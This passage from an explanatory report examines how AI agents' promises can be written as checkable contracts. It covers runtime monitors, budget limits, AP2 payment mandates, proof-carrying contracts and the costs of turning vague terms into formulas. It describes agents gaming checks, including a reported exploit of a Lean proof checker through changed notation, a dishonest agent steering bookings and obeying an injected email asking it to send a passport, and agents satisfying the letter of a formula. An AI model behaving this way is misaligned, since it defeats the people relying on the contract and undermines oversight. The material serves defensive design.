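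Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written rules that permit some requests and forbid others. The agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried 40 tasks in each of seven fields, including banking and healthcare.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% | None |
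| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model as the agent, written instructions blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. However, the benchmark suits the method, because its rules already come as a structured tree of conditions with numerical limits. ContrAgent did less well on recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models, where it caught about 75 per cent of the unsafe runs. Perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded would have raised this figure by only 0.3 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that ContrAgent missed unsafe runs because the contracts didn't cover some violations, rather than because the software misread the records.

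On another benchmark, τ²-bench, they checked 4,464 recorded customer-service conversations against 37 policy rules. They left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database, because these can't be checked from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Depending on the field, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 got the right outcome in all four attempts at 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. This was almost entirely due to one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude got the right outcome without breaking a rule in all four attempts at 19 to 59 per cent of tasks. A total count of breaches can therefore mean little unless someone has decided which rules matter.

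ContrAgent also detected 87 per cent of the unsafe cases in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, and 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. Xiao and Liu belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so a test by an outside group would be valuable.

### Budgets and success scores

Some promises concern totals or results rather than the order of events. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, begin with two research agents that fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Their contracts specify an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, duration, success criteria and conditions for stopping. The main checks are arithmetical:

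```
within budget:   used(r) ≤ budget(r)   for every resource r
fulfilled:       w1·[c1] + w2·[c2] + ... + wk·[ck]  ≥  threshold
```

A resource might be 50 calls to an outside service or $5 of spending. Each criterion in square brackets counts as 1 if the agent meets it and 0 otherwise, and *w* is its weight.

ContrAgent could check whether an agent got approval before spending money, while this framework checks how much the agent spent and how well the job turned out. The weighted score is a poor fit for a promise to another person. Suppose booking the room has a weight of 0.6, staying under $200 and sending a confirmation have weights of 0.2 each, and the threshold is 0.8. An agent that books a room for $250 and sends the confirmation scores 0.8 and fulfills the contract, but someone who was promised a room for under $200 would call that a breach. The drafter can avoid this by requiring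 the agent to meet every criterion.

Criteria such as "accuracy above 95 per cent" also need somebody to measure the accuracy, since it doesn't appear in a log of calls. Even the budget rule is ambiguous when an agent makes exactly 50 of its 50 permitted calls. The agent is within budget by the first formula, but under the framework's table of state changes, a contract is violated as soon as use reaches the limit.

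In Ye and Tan's experiments, the contracts cut the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 90 per cent in workflows with repeated rounds. No agent that received part of another's budget exceeded its share. These results are good evidence that the limits control resource use, but the experiments did not test whether agents keep promises to one another.

### What a payment mandate can check

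Payment companies are building such checks into purchases by AI agents. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets authentication standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that is developing it.

Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user authorizes an agent through signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each mandate starts out open, with limits that the user has approved, and is closed when the agent ties it to one specific purchase. If the user is away, a purchase works like this:

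1. The agent drafts the limits. A separate screen, which no language model may control, shows them to the user, who approves and signs them.
2. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the merchant's record, so that nobody can attach them to a different order.
4. The merchant checks the closed checkout mandate against the user's limits. The provider of the payment credentials does the same for the payment mandate. Both must use ordinary code for this, even if they use language models elsewhere.
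5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

A user who is present can skip the limits and sign the closed mandates directly.

| Part of the purchase | Form in the current specification | Can code check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | List of allowed merchants | Yes |
| Product | Lists of acceptable product numbers, with quantities | Yes |
| Price | Highest and, if wanted, lowest amount, in a named currency | Yes |
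| Repeat payments | Frequency, maximum number and total budget | Yes, if the verifier keeps a running total |
| Payment date | Earliest and latest date | Yes |
| Delivery | Text in a sample order: "Standard Shipping" | Not with the built-in limits |
| Returns | Text in a sample order: "30-day returns" | Not with the built-in limits |
| Taste or quality | No field of its own | No |

The product and seller limits come from AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, and the payment limits come from its *Payment Mandate*. The product rule applies to the whole order as well as to each item. If a user allows one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks, the merchant must reject an order that includes both the red and blue shoes, or one that includes shoes but no socks.

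The 2025 version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate: intent, cart and payment. An intent mandate could mix prose with exact fields. A sample in AP2's *A2A Extension* includes the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", a requirement that the shoes be refundable, and an expiry time, but it doesn't list any merchants or products. Code could compare the expiry time with a clock, but it had no test for "cool". According to AP2's *Core Concepts*, the user also signed the agent's plain-language description of what the user wanted. With the current built-in limits, the agent has to turn "cool red shoes in my size" into a list of particular products before the user signs. Someone still has to judge which shoes are cool, but the user can now see the agent's choices before it spends any money.

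This is harder if the products are not yet on sale. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets, "close to the main stage", for no more than $1,000. The built-in limits can express the number and the price. The agent could express the location by listing acceptable seats, if the seller has already published them. A developer could also define a new kind of limit, such as a maximum row number, and a rule for evaluating it. However, AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a merchant whose software does not recognize a limit to treat it as failed. The merchant can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly, but the tickets may have sold out by then.

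Exact fields can still contain drafting errors. The specification defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but the example next to the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read this as cents would reject any price above about a dollar. The definition of the total budget leaves unclear whether the figure is in dollars or cents.

Mandates also limit only what the buyer's agent may do and do not list the seller's conditions that it accepts, such as a cancellation fee. Another open standard, the Legal Context Protocol, records those conditions and halts riskier choices until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). In its example, a consumer who asks for a vacation under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it.

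### When the records can be trusted

A monitor can check only records, which can be false or missing. AP2's checkout receipt shows whether the order succeeded and gives an order number, but it has no field for delivery, so a merchant could issue a valid receipt, take the money and send nothing. The specification describes the mandates and receipts as evidence of what "the user, and each role saw" at the time of purchase. Verifiable Intent, a companion system from Mastercard, can't prove delivery either. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as proof of what the user actually approved.

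The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, records some of what happens after the sale. In its *Schema Reference* (2026), an entry for a refund, return or dispute has a time, a status and an optional free-text reason, such as "Defective item". A program can use the entry to check that the merchant recorded a refund on Tuesday, but not whether the item was defective.

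In the beef contract, the seller has to deliver before 15 June. Before relying on a report that the beef arrived, the monitor has to verify who sent the report and that nobody has altered it since. A digital signature can establish both. The report also has to identify the order, or the seller could use one delivery note for two contracts, and its time has to come from a clock that both sides trust. A signed report can still be false, because the seller gains from reporting a delivery that never happened and the buyer may gain from denying a real one. A carrier has less reason to lie, but it may know only that it unloaded a 500 kg pallet, so somebody who can recognize AAA beef has to confirm the grade.

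A breach is harder to establish than on-time delivery, which a single reliable record is enough to show. A missing record on 15 June establishes a breach only if every delivery produces a record and every record reaches the monitor. If the warehouse scanner is offline that morning, the monitor will report a breach even though the beef is already in the cold store. The monitor should therefore query the carrier or the warehouse before anyone acts on a missed deadline, and the parties should be able to correct the verdict.

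Evidence is easier to get when the promised result is digital. The monitor can look up a payment in the bank's ledger or a booking in the room calendar without relying on what the agent says. This matters because one of ContrAgent's tests checks what the agent wrote. If a drafter used that test for `booked`, the message "I've booked the room" would satisfy the formula even if no room was booked. Tests that read tool replies still depend on the software around the agent to report those replies faithfully. Xiao and colleagues assume that it does and treat attacks on that channel as out of scope.

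For some promises, the record doesn't show whether the agent kept them. An agent that agrees to "consider" an offer may produce the same trace whether or not it does. If it promises to look for the best price, the log shows which offers it found but not the cheaper ones it missed. Promises of secrecy are also hard to check, because an agent can disclose information in a different form. ContrAgent traces information by matching values, which does not work once a model has reworded them. A rule against sending out the figure $98,000 would miss a message that puts someone's salary at "just under six figures". Checks on tool calls also miss harm done through words alone. In tests with hidden malicious instructions, 82 per cent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call.

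The parties can sometimes replace a promise that is hard to check, such as a promise to search thoroughly, with one that leaves better evidence. For example, the agent could promise to compare at least five hotels and send the organiser the list. A monitor can count the hotels on the list, though the agent may have picked five unsuitable ones.

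## Can a breach be blocked before it happens?

A monitor that reads the trace afterwards can report that an agent emailed a passport to a stranger, but the email can't be undone. Preventing that kind of harm requires a check before the tool call runs. ContrAgent can do this by comparing each proposed call with a set of rules, but whoever writes the rules has to foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do damage. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives that work to the agent. The parties write down only the conditions that must always hold, such as staying within a total budget, and the agent has to prove that each call it proposes will preserve them. Software called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

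The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997 for running programs from untrusted sources. The producer of a program attaches a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is easy because a finished proof lists every step, and a small program can compare each step with the rules of logic. The untrusted party therefore does the harder work of finding the proof, and if it makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the proof fails the check and the call doesn't run.

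### The contract and the obligation

The paper's main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency. The family's agent hires the agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission, and the agency wants to be sure it will receive its €300 fee. So both sign one formal contract, and the agency's agent works inside the Airlock, a closed environment that runs open software. Before signing, both parties verify which version of the software is running. The Airlock holds the passport and keeps the fee in escrow, so neither side can take the money until the contract releases it.

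A contract has six parts:

| Part | Symbol | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| States | Σ | All possible records of spending, bookings, ratings, passport recipients, visa status and time |
| Constraint | C | The conditions that the records must meet at every moment |
| View | View | What the agent may see, which is everything except the passport's contents |
| Tools | 𝒯 | Rate a hotel, book, download mail, send the passport, settle |
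| Control step | ctrl | A routine that only the Airlock can run, which starts the contract and ends it at the deadline |
| Stopping test | stop | Whether the contract is inactive, for example because it has been settled |

Slightly simplified, the constraint and the agent's goal are:

```
C:     spent ≤ 2000
       and every recipient of the passport is the consulate
       and rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

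Goal:  each of nights 1, 2 and 3 has a booking, and visa = granted
```

The constraint has to hold the whole time, and the goal only when the agent claims the fee.

Each tool T comes with a model, D_T(i, s, s'), which lists the states s' that can occur while the tool runs with input i from state s. The list has to include half-finished operations, errors, and changes from outside, such as new mail. The Airlock uses the model to work out what the agent must prove, which the paper calls the call's obligation. If v is what the agent can see, the obligation is:

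```
Obl_T(i, v):   for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s),
               (1) D_T(i, s, s') for at least one s', and
               (2) C(s') for every s' with D_T(i, s, s')
```

The agent sees only part of the state, so its proof has to cover every state that would look the same to it. The proof has to show that, in each of these states, nothing the tool or the outside world might do during the call would break the constraint.

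Condition (1) stops the agent from running a call that the model does not describe. A model can leave out some inputs or starting states, and condition (2) alone would allow calls in those cases, because it is trivially true when there is no s' to check. Condition (1) also lets the parties lock a tool. The model for `settle` contains no outcomes unless the goal holds, so the agent can use the tool only by proving that it has reached the goal.

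Many obligations reduce to a simple condition. To send the passport, the agent has to show that the recipient is the consulate. To pay at most *q* euros, it has to show that `spent + q ≤ 2000`.

Finding a proof takes time, and the records may change meanwhile. Each request therefore includes the view it relies on and a number *n*. The proof must hold for every state reachable within *n* control steps. If the Airlock has run more than *n* control steps before it accepts the proof, the call doesn't run.

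Control steps matter most when a constraint can break while the agent does nothing. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the limit is €1,000, the jobs cost €10 a minute, and shutting them down takes up to five minutes. A program that began the shutdown when the bill reached €1,000 could overspend by €50, so the constraint has to include the cost of shutting down. If the control step runs every three minutes, it can leave the jobs running only if the bill will stay within €1,000 after eight more minutes of charges, three until the next check and five for the shutdown. At €930, eight more minutes could bring the bill to €1,010, so the control step stops the jobs, and the final bill is at most €980.

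### A session with a dishonest agent

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the travel contract with a session in which the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission.

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for night 1 at €260 | Rejected, because the hotel has no recorded rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | 5 |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere again | 5, from the record |
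| Rate Hotel Aurora | 8 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for night 1 at €900 | Booked, with €900 of the budget committed |
| Download the latest mail | A message asks for the passport to go to x@visa.io |
| Send the passport to x@visa.io | Rejected, because the address is not the consulate's |
| Settle | Rejected, because the visa is still pending |
| Settle, after the bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa | The Airlock pays the agency €300 |

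The Airlock rejects the calls because the statements the agent would have to prove are false. It does this without recognising the conflict of interest or the fake message from the visa office. The agent can't send the passport some other way, because it never receives the file and every tool that can send the file records the recipient. After a rejection, the agent gets the reason and can correct its proof or try something else.

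The €900 night shows the benefit of stating only a total. A rule that capped each night at €600 would also keep three nights within €2,000, but it would reject this booking even if the other two nights cost €500 each, for a total of €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe test is more permissive than the obligation, given the same models and the same view. This advantage is small in the travel contract, where ordinary code could add up the payments, compare an address with a list and check that a rating is at least 7. Proofs are more useful for clauses that no program can decide in general, because the Airlock only has to check a proof about one call. The paper's worked examples mostly involve arithmetic and lists, so they don't show how useful this is in practice.

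The final payment protects the agency, because the family can't withhold the fee once the agent has proved the goal. But if the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back. An agency that had booked every night would earn nothing because of a decision it didn't control, so a careful agency would negotiate the refund term before signing.

### How the contract handles "a good hotel"

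No formula determines which hotels suit a family, so the parties appoint what the paper calls an expert, here a particular model with a particular prompt, both fixed at signing. The model rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the `rate` tool records its answer. The formal clause refers only to the recorded number, as `rating(h) ≥ 7`. A human reviewer could also be the expert.

This device makes the clause exact, even though "good" is still vague. A proof shows that the record contains a rating of at least 7, not that the family will like the hotel. The agency has promised a hotel that the named model rates at 7 or more. As with Singh's promise to make the sky appear green, this is a different promise from the one in ordinary language.

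Recording the model's rating stops the agent from asking again until it gets a high enough one. Suppose a model gives a poor hotel a 7 once in ten attempts. An agent that could ask 20 times would get at least one 7 about 88 per cent of the time. Under the travel contract, the same hotel with the same evidence always gets the recorded rating.

The agency can still influence the result. The contract doesn't limit how many hotels its agent can submit for rating, so the agent could submit dozens of partner hotels and book one that the model overrates. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the model on borderline and adversarial examples before signing, and specifying what evidence it receives and when new evidence justifies a new rating. These precautions make the rating harder to manipulate, but the parties would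 have to test separately whether it matches the family's judgement.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The central theorem depends on seven assumptions. If they are true, the protection the parties specified holds in the real world at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes. This applies to any agent, including a malicious one, and any sequence of requests. If the contract settles, the goal was true when settlement began. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

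The contract starts in a state that meets the constraint. From any state that meets it, neither a call with an accepted proof nor a control step can lead to one that violates it, so no sequence of these steps can either. The remaining assumptions connect the records to the world.

The Airlock can block an act that the contract forbids, but it can't make an agent do what the contract requires. An agent that does nothing violates no part of the constraint, and after 30 days the family has its €300 back but no trip. The contract therefore makes arranging the trip a condition for payment. Similarly, an Airlock could stop the office agent from booking a room that costs too much, but it couldn't make the agent book one.

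| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker has a bug |
| Coverage | The tool models include everything that can happen to the records | The booking tool retries after a timeout and commits the money twice, but its model allows for only one commitment |
| Start and control | The control step starts the contract within the constraint and keeps it there | The routine waits too long before ending the contract |
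| Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof covers | Somebody changes the passport's recipient after the check |
| Fidelity | The records match the world | The payment provider charges more than the agreed maximum |
| Adequacy | If the records meet the constraint, the parties have the protection they want | The clauses omit something the family needs |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own password for the family's email |

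Some of these assumptions can be proved. The Airlock won't start a contract without a certificate showing, for example, that the control step keeps to the constraint. The certificate must also give evidence for the other assumptions, and some of that evidence is about companies and services that a proof can't cover.

A sound checker cannot prevent a breach if it checks the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have exploited a system for submitting Lean proofs by changing its notation. If an agent could redefine the obligation as "true", a trivial proof would pass. The Airlock therefore builds the statement itself, using the signed contract.

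The Airlock records each payment in a ledger before it instructs the payment provider. A merchant might charge the account before any confirmation comes back, so a ledger that waited for receipts could miss money already spent. The Airlock never deletes or reduces an entry, which is safe but can leave part of the budget unusable. If a €900 booking fails after the Airlock has recorded it, only €1,100 is left for the trip. The ledger protects the family only if the provider refuses charges above the recorded maximum, which the Airlock can't force it to do.

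Booking confirmations raise a different problem, because a hotel can send a genuine confirmation and cancel the room later. After the cancellation, the record "the hotel confirmed this booking" is still true, but "the hotel is holding this room" is not. If the goal refers only to confirmations, the agency can therefore collect its fee for a cancelled booking. The goal can instead require the hotel to be holding the room, but then somebody has to vouch that the hotel keeps its reservations.

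The theorem applies to every agent because the agent is isolated. If the agent could also log in to the family's email directly, the tool models would have to include everything it might do there while a tool was running, such as mailing private documents to a stranger. If a breach were always possible, no call could pass, and the system would be safe but useless. The usual solution is a sandbox whose only network connection, if the contract allows one, is to the company that runs the agent's language model. That company still receives whatever the agent sends to the model, so the parties have to decide whether it may see that information.

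Before signing, the parties can list who is responsible for each assumption and which risks they accept. The paper proposes reusable modules so that they don't have to repeat this work. A payment module, for instance, would come with its tool, its model and its proofs, and could be used in contracts with different budgets. Anyone who combined it with a booking module would still have to check that neither interferes with the other.

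### Cheaper proofs and missing clauses

Ciliberto and colleagues have put their definitions and proofs into Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The Lean version makes the theorems' assumptions explicit, but it can't establish that a particular hotel or payment provider meets them. The paper reports no trial with AI agents and leaves practical evaluation to later work. It proposes measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether they complete useful work at an acceptable cost. A trial would have to count completed tasks as well as breaches.

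The labour needed to write proofs was once a serious objection to this approach. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The guarantees cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). These results don't show that an agent can find a difficult proof in the short time before its request expires. But the obligations in the travel contract are far simpler than those for a software library, and Lean's existing automation can handle routine arithmetic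 and short lists of cases.

As proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the harder task. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck in software is moving to specifications, models and assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues give an example for contracts. Suppose a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require both to be for the same place and days. The agency could then book a flight in May and a hotel in June, have a valid proof for every call, and collect its fee.

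According to the paper, once someone has written a formal definition of the family's protection, a proof can establish that the clauses guarantee it. The family has to judge whether the definition captures what they want, and no proof can settle that.

The travel contract has a similar gap. Its goal requires a booking for each of the three nights but doesn't mention a place, so three hotels in three different countries would satisfy it. A human travel agent wouldn't read the request that way, but an AI agent looking for the cheapest way to earn the fee might, and the Airlock wouldn't stop it.

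Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a "formalizer" agent could help the parties find such gaps. It would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that the parties might not want. The family could then see the trip with mismatched dates before signing and add the missing condition. The paper includes no test of this idea. A formalizer would help more with requirements that are obvious once somebody points them out, such as matching dates, than with requirements the family can't state exactly.

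## What is lost when a vague term becomes a formula?

The family in the travel contract wanted "a good hotel", and the organiser wanted a room at "a reasonable price". A drafter can replace either phrase with a number that a program can check, but the number may not match what the person had in mind, and sometimes the person had not yet decided. How much is lost depends on whether the original wording was ambiguous, vague, open-textured or incomplete.

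### Ambiguity, vagueness, open texture and gaps

A wording is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. Suppose that on Wednesday 10 June the office agent promises a room for "next Friday". Some people would take this to mean 12 June and others 19 June. Both readings are exact, so once the agent says which date it meant, a formula can express the promise without losing any meaning.

"Reasonable price" is vague because it has borderline cases, such as $210 for a meeting of thirty people. The speaker can't remove them by explaining what she meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "noonish", which does not mean "within ten minutes of noon" or any other exact interval.

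More information settles only some borderline cases. If the organiser doubts that a room is big enough, a floor plan may settle the matter. In other cases no further facts would help, because the word itself has no exact boundary. Vagueness also leads to the sorites paradox. If $180 is reasonable, then surely $180.01 is too, and repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that $2,000 is reasonable. A price cap blocks that conclusion, but the exact cent at which it is set is arbitrary.

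Open texture is the possibility of a case that even a seemingly precise term does not settle. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in his 1945 paper "Verifiability" (quoted in Shapiro and Roberts, *Open Texture and Analyticity*, 2019). He imagines a cat that grows to a gigantic size, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Neither word is vague in ordinary use, but ordinary use doesn't settle whether it applies in these cases. Waismann thinks more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from. A real example is "mother", which was clear until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child.

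The word "booked" could become ambiguous in the same way. A confirmed booking normally means that the venue is keeping the room for the customer. Suppose a venue begins to sell confirmed bookings that its software may resell to a higher bidder until an hour before the meeting. What the agent and the organiser wrote doesn't settle whether buying one counts as booking a room. If the term has been formalized as a check for the word "confirmed" in the tool's reply, the monitor would still report the promise as kept, making it easier to overlook that the question is open.

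The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart took up the phrase "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is part of the rule's "core of certainty", while roller skates and bicycles fall in its "penumbra of doubt". Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart's notion is closer to ordinary vagueness than to Waismann's idea. The difference matters to a drafter because a park authority can list bicycles and roller skates, which it knows about, but can't list what nobody has thought of. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces Waismann's account to Ludwig Wittgenstein and finds advantages in Wittgenstein's version.

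Hart's explanation of why rules leave some cases unsettled also applies to private promises. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the same book, he points to two human handicaps. People don't know all the circumstances that will arise, so they haven't decided what they would want in them. The people who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars, but until a child turns up with an electric toy car, they haven't chosen between quiet and the child's pleasure. Hart warns that fixing a term's meaning too rigidly settles such questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

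An agreement can also be incomplete although every word in it is clear. Suppose the organiser cancels the meeting after the agent has paid a $50 deposit. The promise contains no term about who bears the loss. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, give the two reasons that economists usually offer for such gaps. It costs too much to foresee and provide for every circumstance, and some facts are too hard to prove to a court. Critics objected that the economic theory of incomplete contracts lacked rigorous foundations, and Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered with a formal model. (This Hart is the economist Oliver Hart.)

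Scott and Triantis distinguish a contract that states what the parties owe in every case from one that also sets different terms for the cases that call for them. A $200 cap covers every Friday, including one when a trade fair has filled the town, so the formula has no visible gap but gives the wrong answer for that Friday.

### A price cap for the room

The following example is constructed. The office agent books rooms for several meetings, and somebody asks the organiser afterwards whether each price was reasonable. The drafter first tries a simple cap, then a longer formula that allows for the number of guests and for scarcity:

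```
cap:      price ≤ 200

longer:   limit = 60 + 5 × guests
          if fewer than 3 comparable rooms are free:  limit = 1.5 × limit
          price ≤ limit
```

| Offer | Guests | Price | Circumstances | Organiser | Cap | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $90 | Ordinary day | Reasonable | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | 10 | $190 | Ordinary day | Unreasonable | Accepts (error) | Rejects |
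| C | 60 | $320 | Ordinary day | Reasonable | Rejects (error) | Accepts |
| D | 30 | $290 | Trade fair, two rooms free | Reasonable | Rejects (error) | Accepts |
| E | 30 | $195 | Ordinary day, builders drilling next door | Unreasonable | Accepts (error) | Accepts (error) |
| F | 30 | $300 | Two rooms free, because the agent waited until Friday morning | Unreasonable | Rejects | Accepts (error) |

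The cap gets four of the six prices wrong. It accepts two that the organiser considers unreasonable and rejects two that she considers reasonable. No single cap would get all six right, because she turned down $190 and approved $320. A cap of $150 would make only two errors, but both would be rejections of reasonable prices, and the sixty guests would have nowhere to meet.

The longer formula also makes two errors, in both cases accepting an offer it should reject. It accepts Offer E because it has no term for noise. It accepts Offer F, which the simple cap rejected, because the drafter raised the limit for times when rooms are scarce. The drafter did this so that an agent that has to book during a trade fair wouldn't be penalized, but the higher limit also applies to an agent that books late.

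The added precision causes other problems. The parties now have to agree on four numbers instead of one, and six verdicts are far too few to show that the numbers will work for the seventh offer. Someone has to choose a website and a time to count the free rooms, and decide which of them are "comparable", which is another vague word. The limit can also change abruptly. For thirty guests, it is $210 when three rooms are free and $315 when two are, so a stranger's booking across town can raise it by $105.

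More conditions could deal with noise and late booking, but each would repair a case that somebody has already noticed. Li (2026) goes further in *Metis AI*, claiming that some practical knowledge takes shape only in dealing with a particular situation and that formalizing it destroys it. Li supports this with argument rather than experiments, and "destroys" seems too strong here, because the organiser can still tell that $300 was too much. But under the formula, her judgement no longer decides whether the agent kept its promise.

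A graded test would represent the vague word better than a sharp limit does. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts a fixed threshold for "tall" with a smooth curve, produced by letting the threshold vary around an average. Suppose people's limits for a room for thirty on an ordinary day centre on $200, with a standard deviation of $20. About 84 per cent would then accept $180, half would accept $200, and 16 per cent would accept $220. The monitor could accept prices that at least 90 per cent of people would accept, reject those that at most 10 per cent would, and refer the rest, between about $174 and $226, to the organiser.

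This replaces one sharp line with two, and the new lines are no less arbitrary. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. The border between day and night is unclear, and so is the point at which twilight begins. Still, a mistake at the edge of the middle band does less harm than one at a cap. The organiser gets an unnecessary question, or isn't asked about a price that nearly everyone would accept, but nobody wrongly reports a serious breach.

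### Paying for precision early or late

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the standard account of the drawbacks of precision, compares rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, with standards, whose content an adjudicator supplies afterwards. Rules typically take more effort to create, while standards typically take more effort to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever later judges what they did. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. An agent can check a price against a cap before it books, but if the term is "a reasonable price", it has to predict how the organiser will react.

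Scott and Triantis compare a contract for a widget weighing ten pounds with a contract for a widget of "merchantable quality". In a dispute over weight, the court only has to decide whose evidence to believe, but in a dispute over merchantable quality, it must first decide which features make a widget merchantable and how much each counts. However, the parties pay for that work only if a dispute arises, and only for the circumstances that actually occurred. With a precise contract, they pay in advance for circumstances that may never occur.

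A rough calculation, again with invented figures, shows when a precise term is worth the time it takes to agree on. Suppose the longer price formula takes an hour to agree on, while the word "reasonable" takes no time. If one booking in twenty leads to a half-hour argument about the price, arguments take an average of 1.5 minutes per booking. If the formula prevented all of them, it would save that hour after 40 bookings. If it prevented half, it would need 80. The formula makes no sense for one meeting, but a company that books 500 rooms a year should consider it.

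Language models can write a formula in seconds, which reduces the work of drafting, but the organiser still has to decide what she would pay during a trade fair. If language models also made disputes cheaper to settle, vague terms would become more attractive again.

A contract can use both precise and vague terms. Scott and Triantis expect precise terms where future events are unlikely to affect how well a measure works, and vague ones where they are likely to. The number of chairs a meeting needs is a good measure of room size in any week, but a fair price changes with the market. A single clause can combine the two, as in "a reasonable price, and never more than $400". The parties can also adjust who has to prove what. For example, the agent might be free to book at up to $200 but have to justify any higher price with three quotes and the time it began looking. In the constructed list,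 this rule would expose the late booking in offer F and allow the trade-fair price in offer D, but it would not catch offer B, the overpriced room for ten.

Thomas (2023) points out in *Rational Contract Design* that this theory, though long accepted by scholars, is hardly known to practising lawyers and ignores how people typically negotiate. The calculation above assumes that the agent's office and the organiser both want the lowest total cost. But an agent that bargains for one side might prefer a vague term because it expects to win the argument later.

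### Leaving a term vague on purpose

Cost can't be the only reason for gaps, because contracts often omit events that the parties could easily foresee and describe. Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Oliver Hart make this point in a working paper, *More Is Less*, whose abstract appears in Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013). They argue that parties sometimes leave a gap because an explicit clause would make it harder to renegotiate. The clause becomes a reference point that each side uses to judge what it deserves. If the room promise allowed $300 during trade fairs, an agent that had to book during a rail strike might feel entitled to $300 as well, and the organiser might answer that the clause covers only trade fairs. Without the trade-fair clause, they would have discussed the strike on its merits.

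Exact terms also make it easier to keep the letter of a promise while defeating its purpose. Li connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. With a cap on the price, a venue can charge $199 for the room and $80 for cleaning, or offer the room free in return for the guests' email addresses. An agent could accept either deal without bad intentions, just by searching for the offer that scores best under the formula. The more offers it can search, the more likely it is to find one that the drafter overlooked. "Reasonable" leaves less room for this, because the organiser can object to any feature of the deal.

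*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the reward that designers specify for an AI system to an incomplete contract. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. A human worker with the same instructions walks around the vase without being told to, because law and custom supply what the instructions leave out. Designers cannot write a complete reward, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract, so the paper suggests building systems that can fill gaps from the norms of the community, as people do.

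An agent that runs on one of today's language models and has the original English sentence has much of the background that the robot lacked, including the fact that people don't want their vases broken. It has less reason to use that background if its operator rewards or pays it solely by the monitor's verdict. This is a good reason to give the agent the English promise along with the formula, and to treat a "satisfied" verdict as evidence that it kept the promise rather than as the whole test.

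### The case against contracts as code

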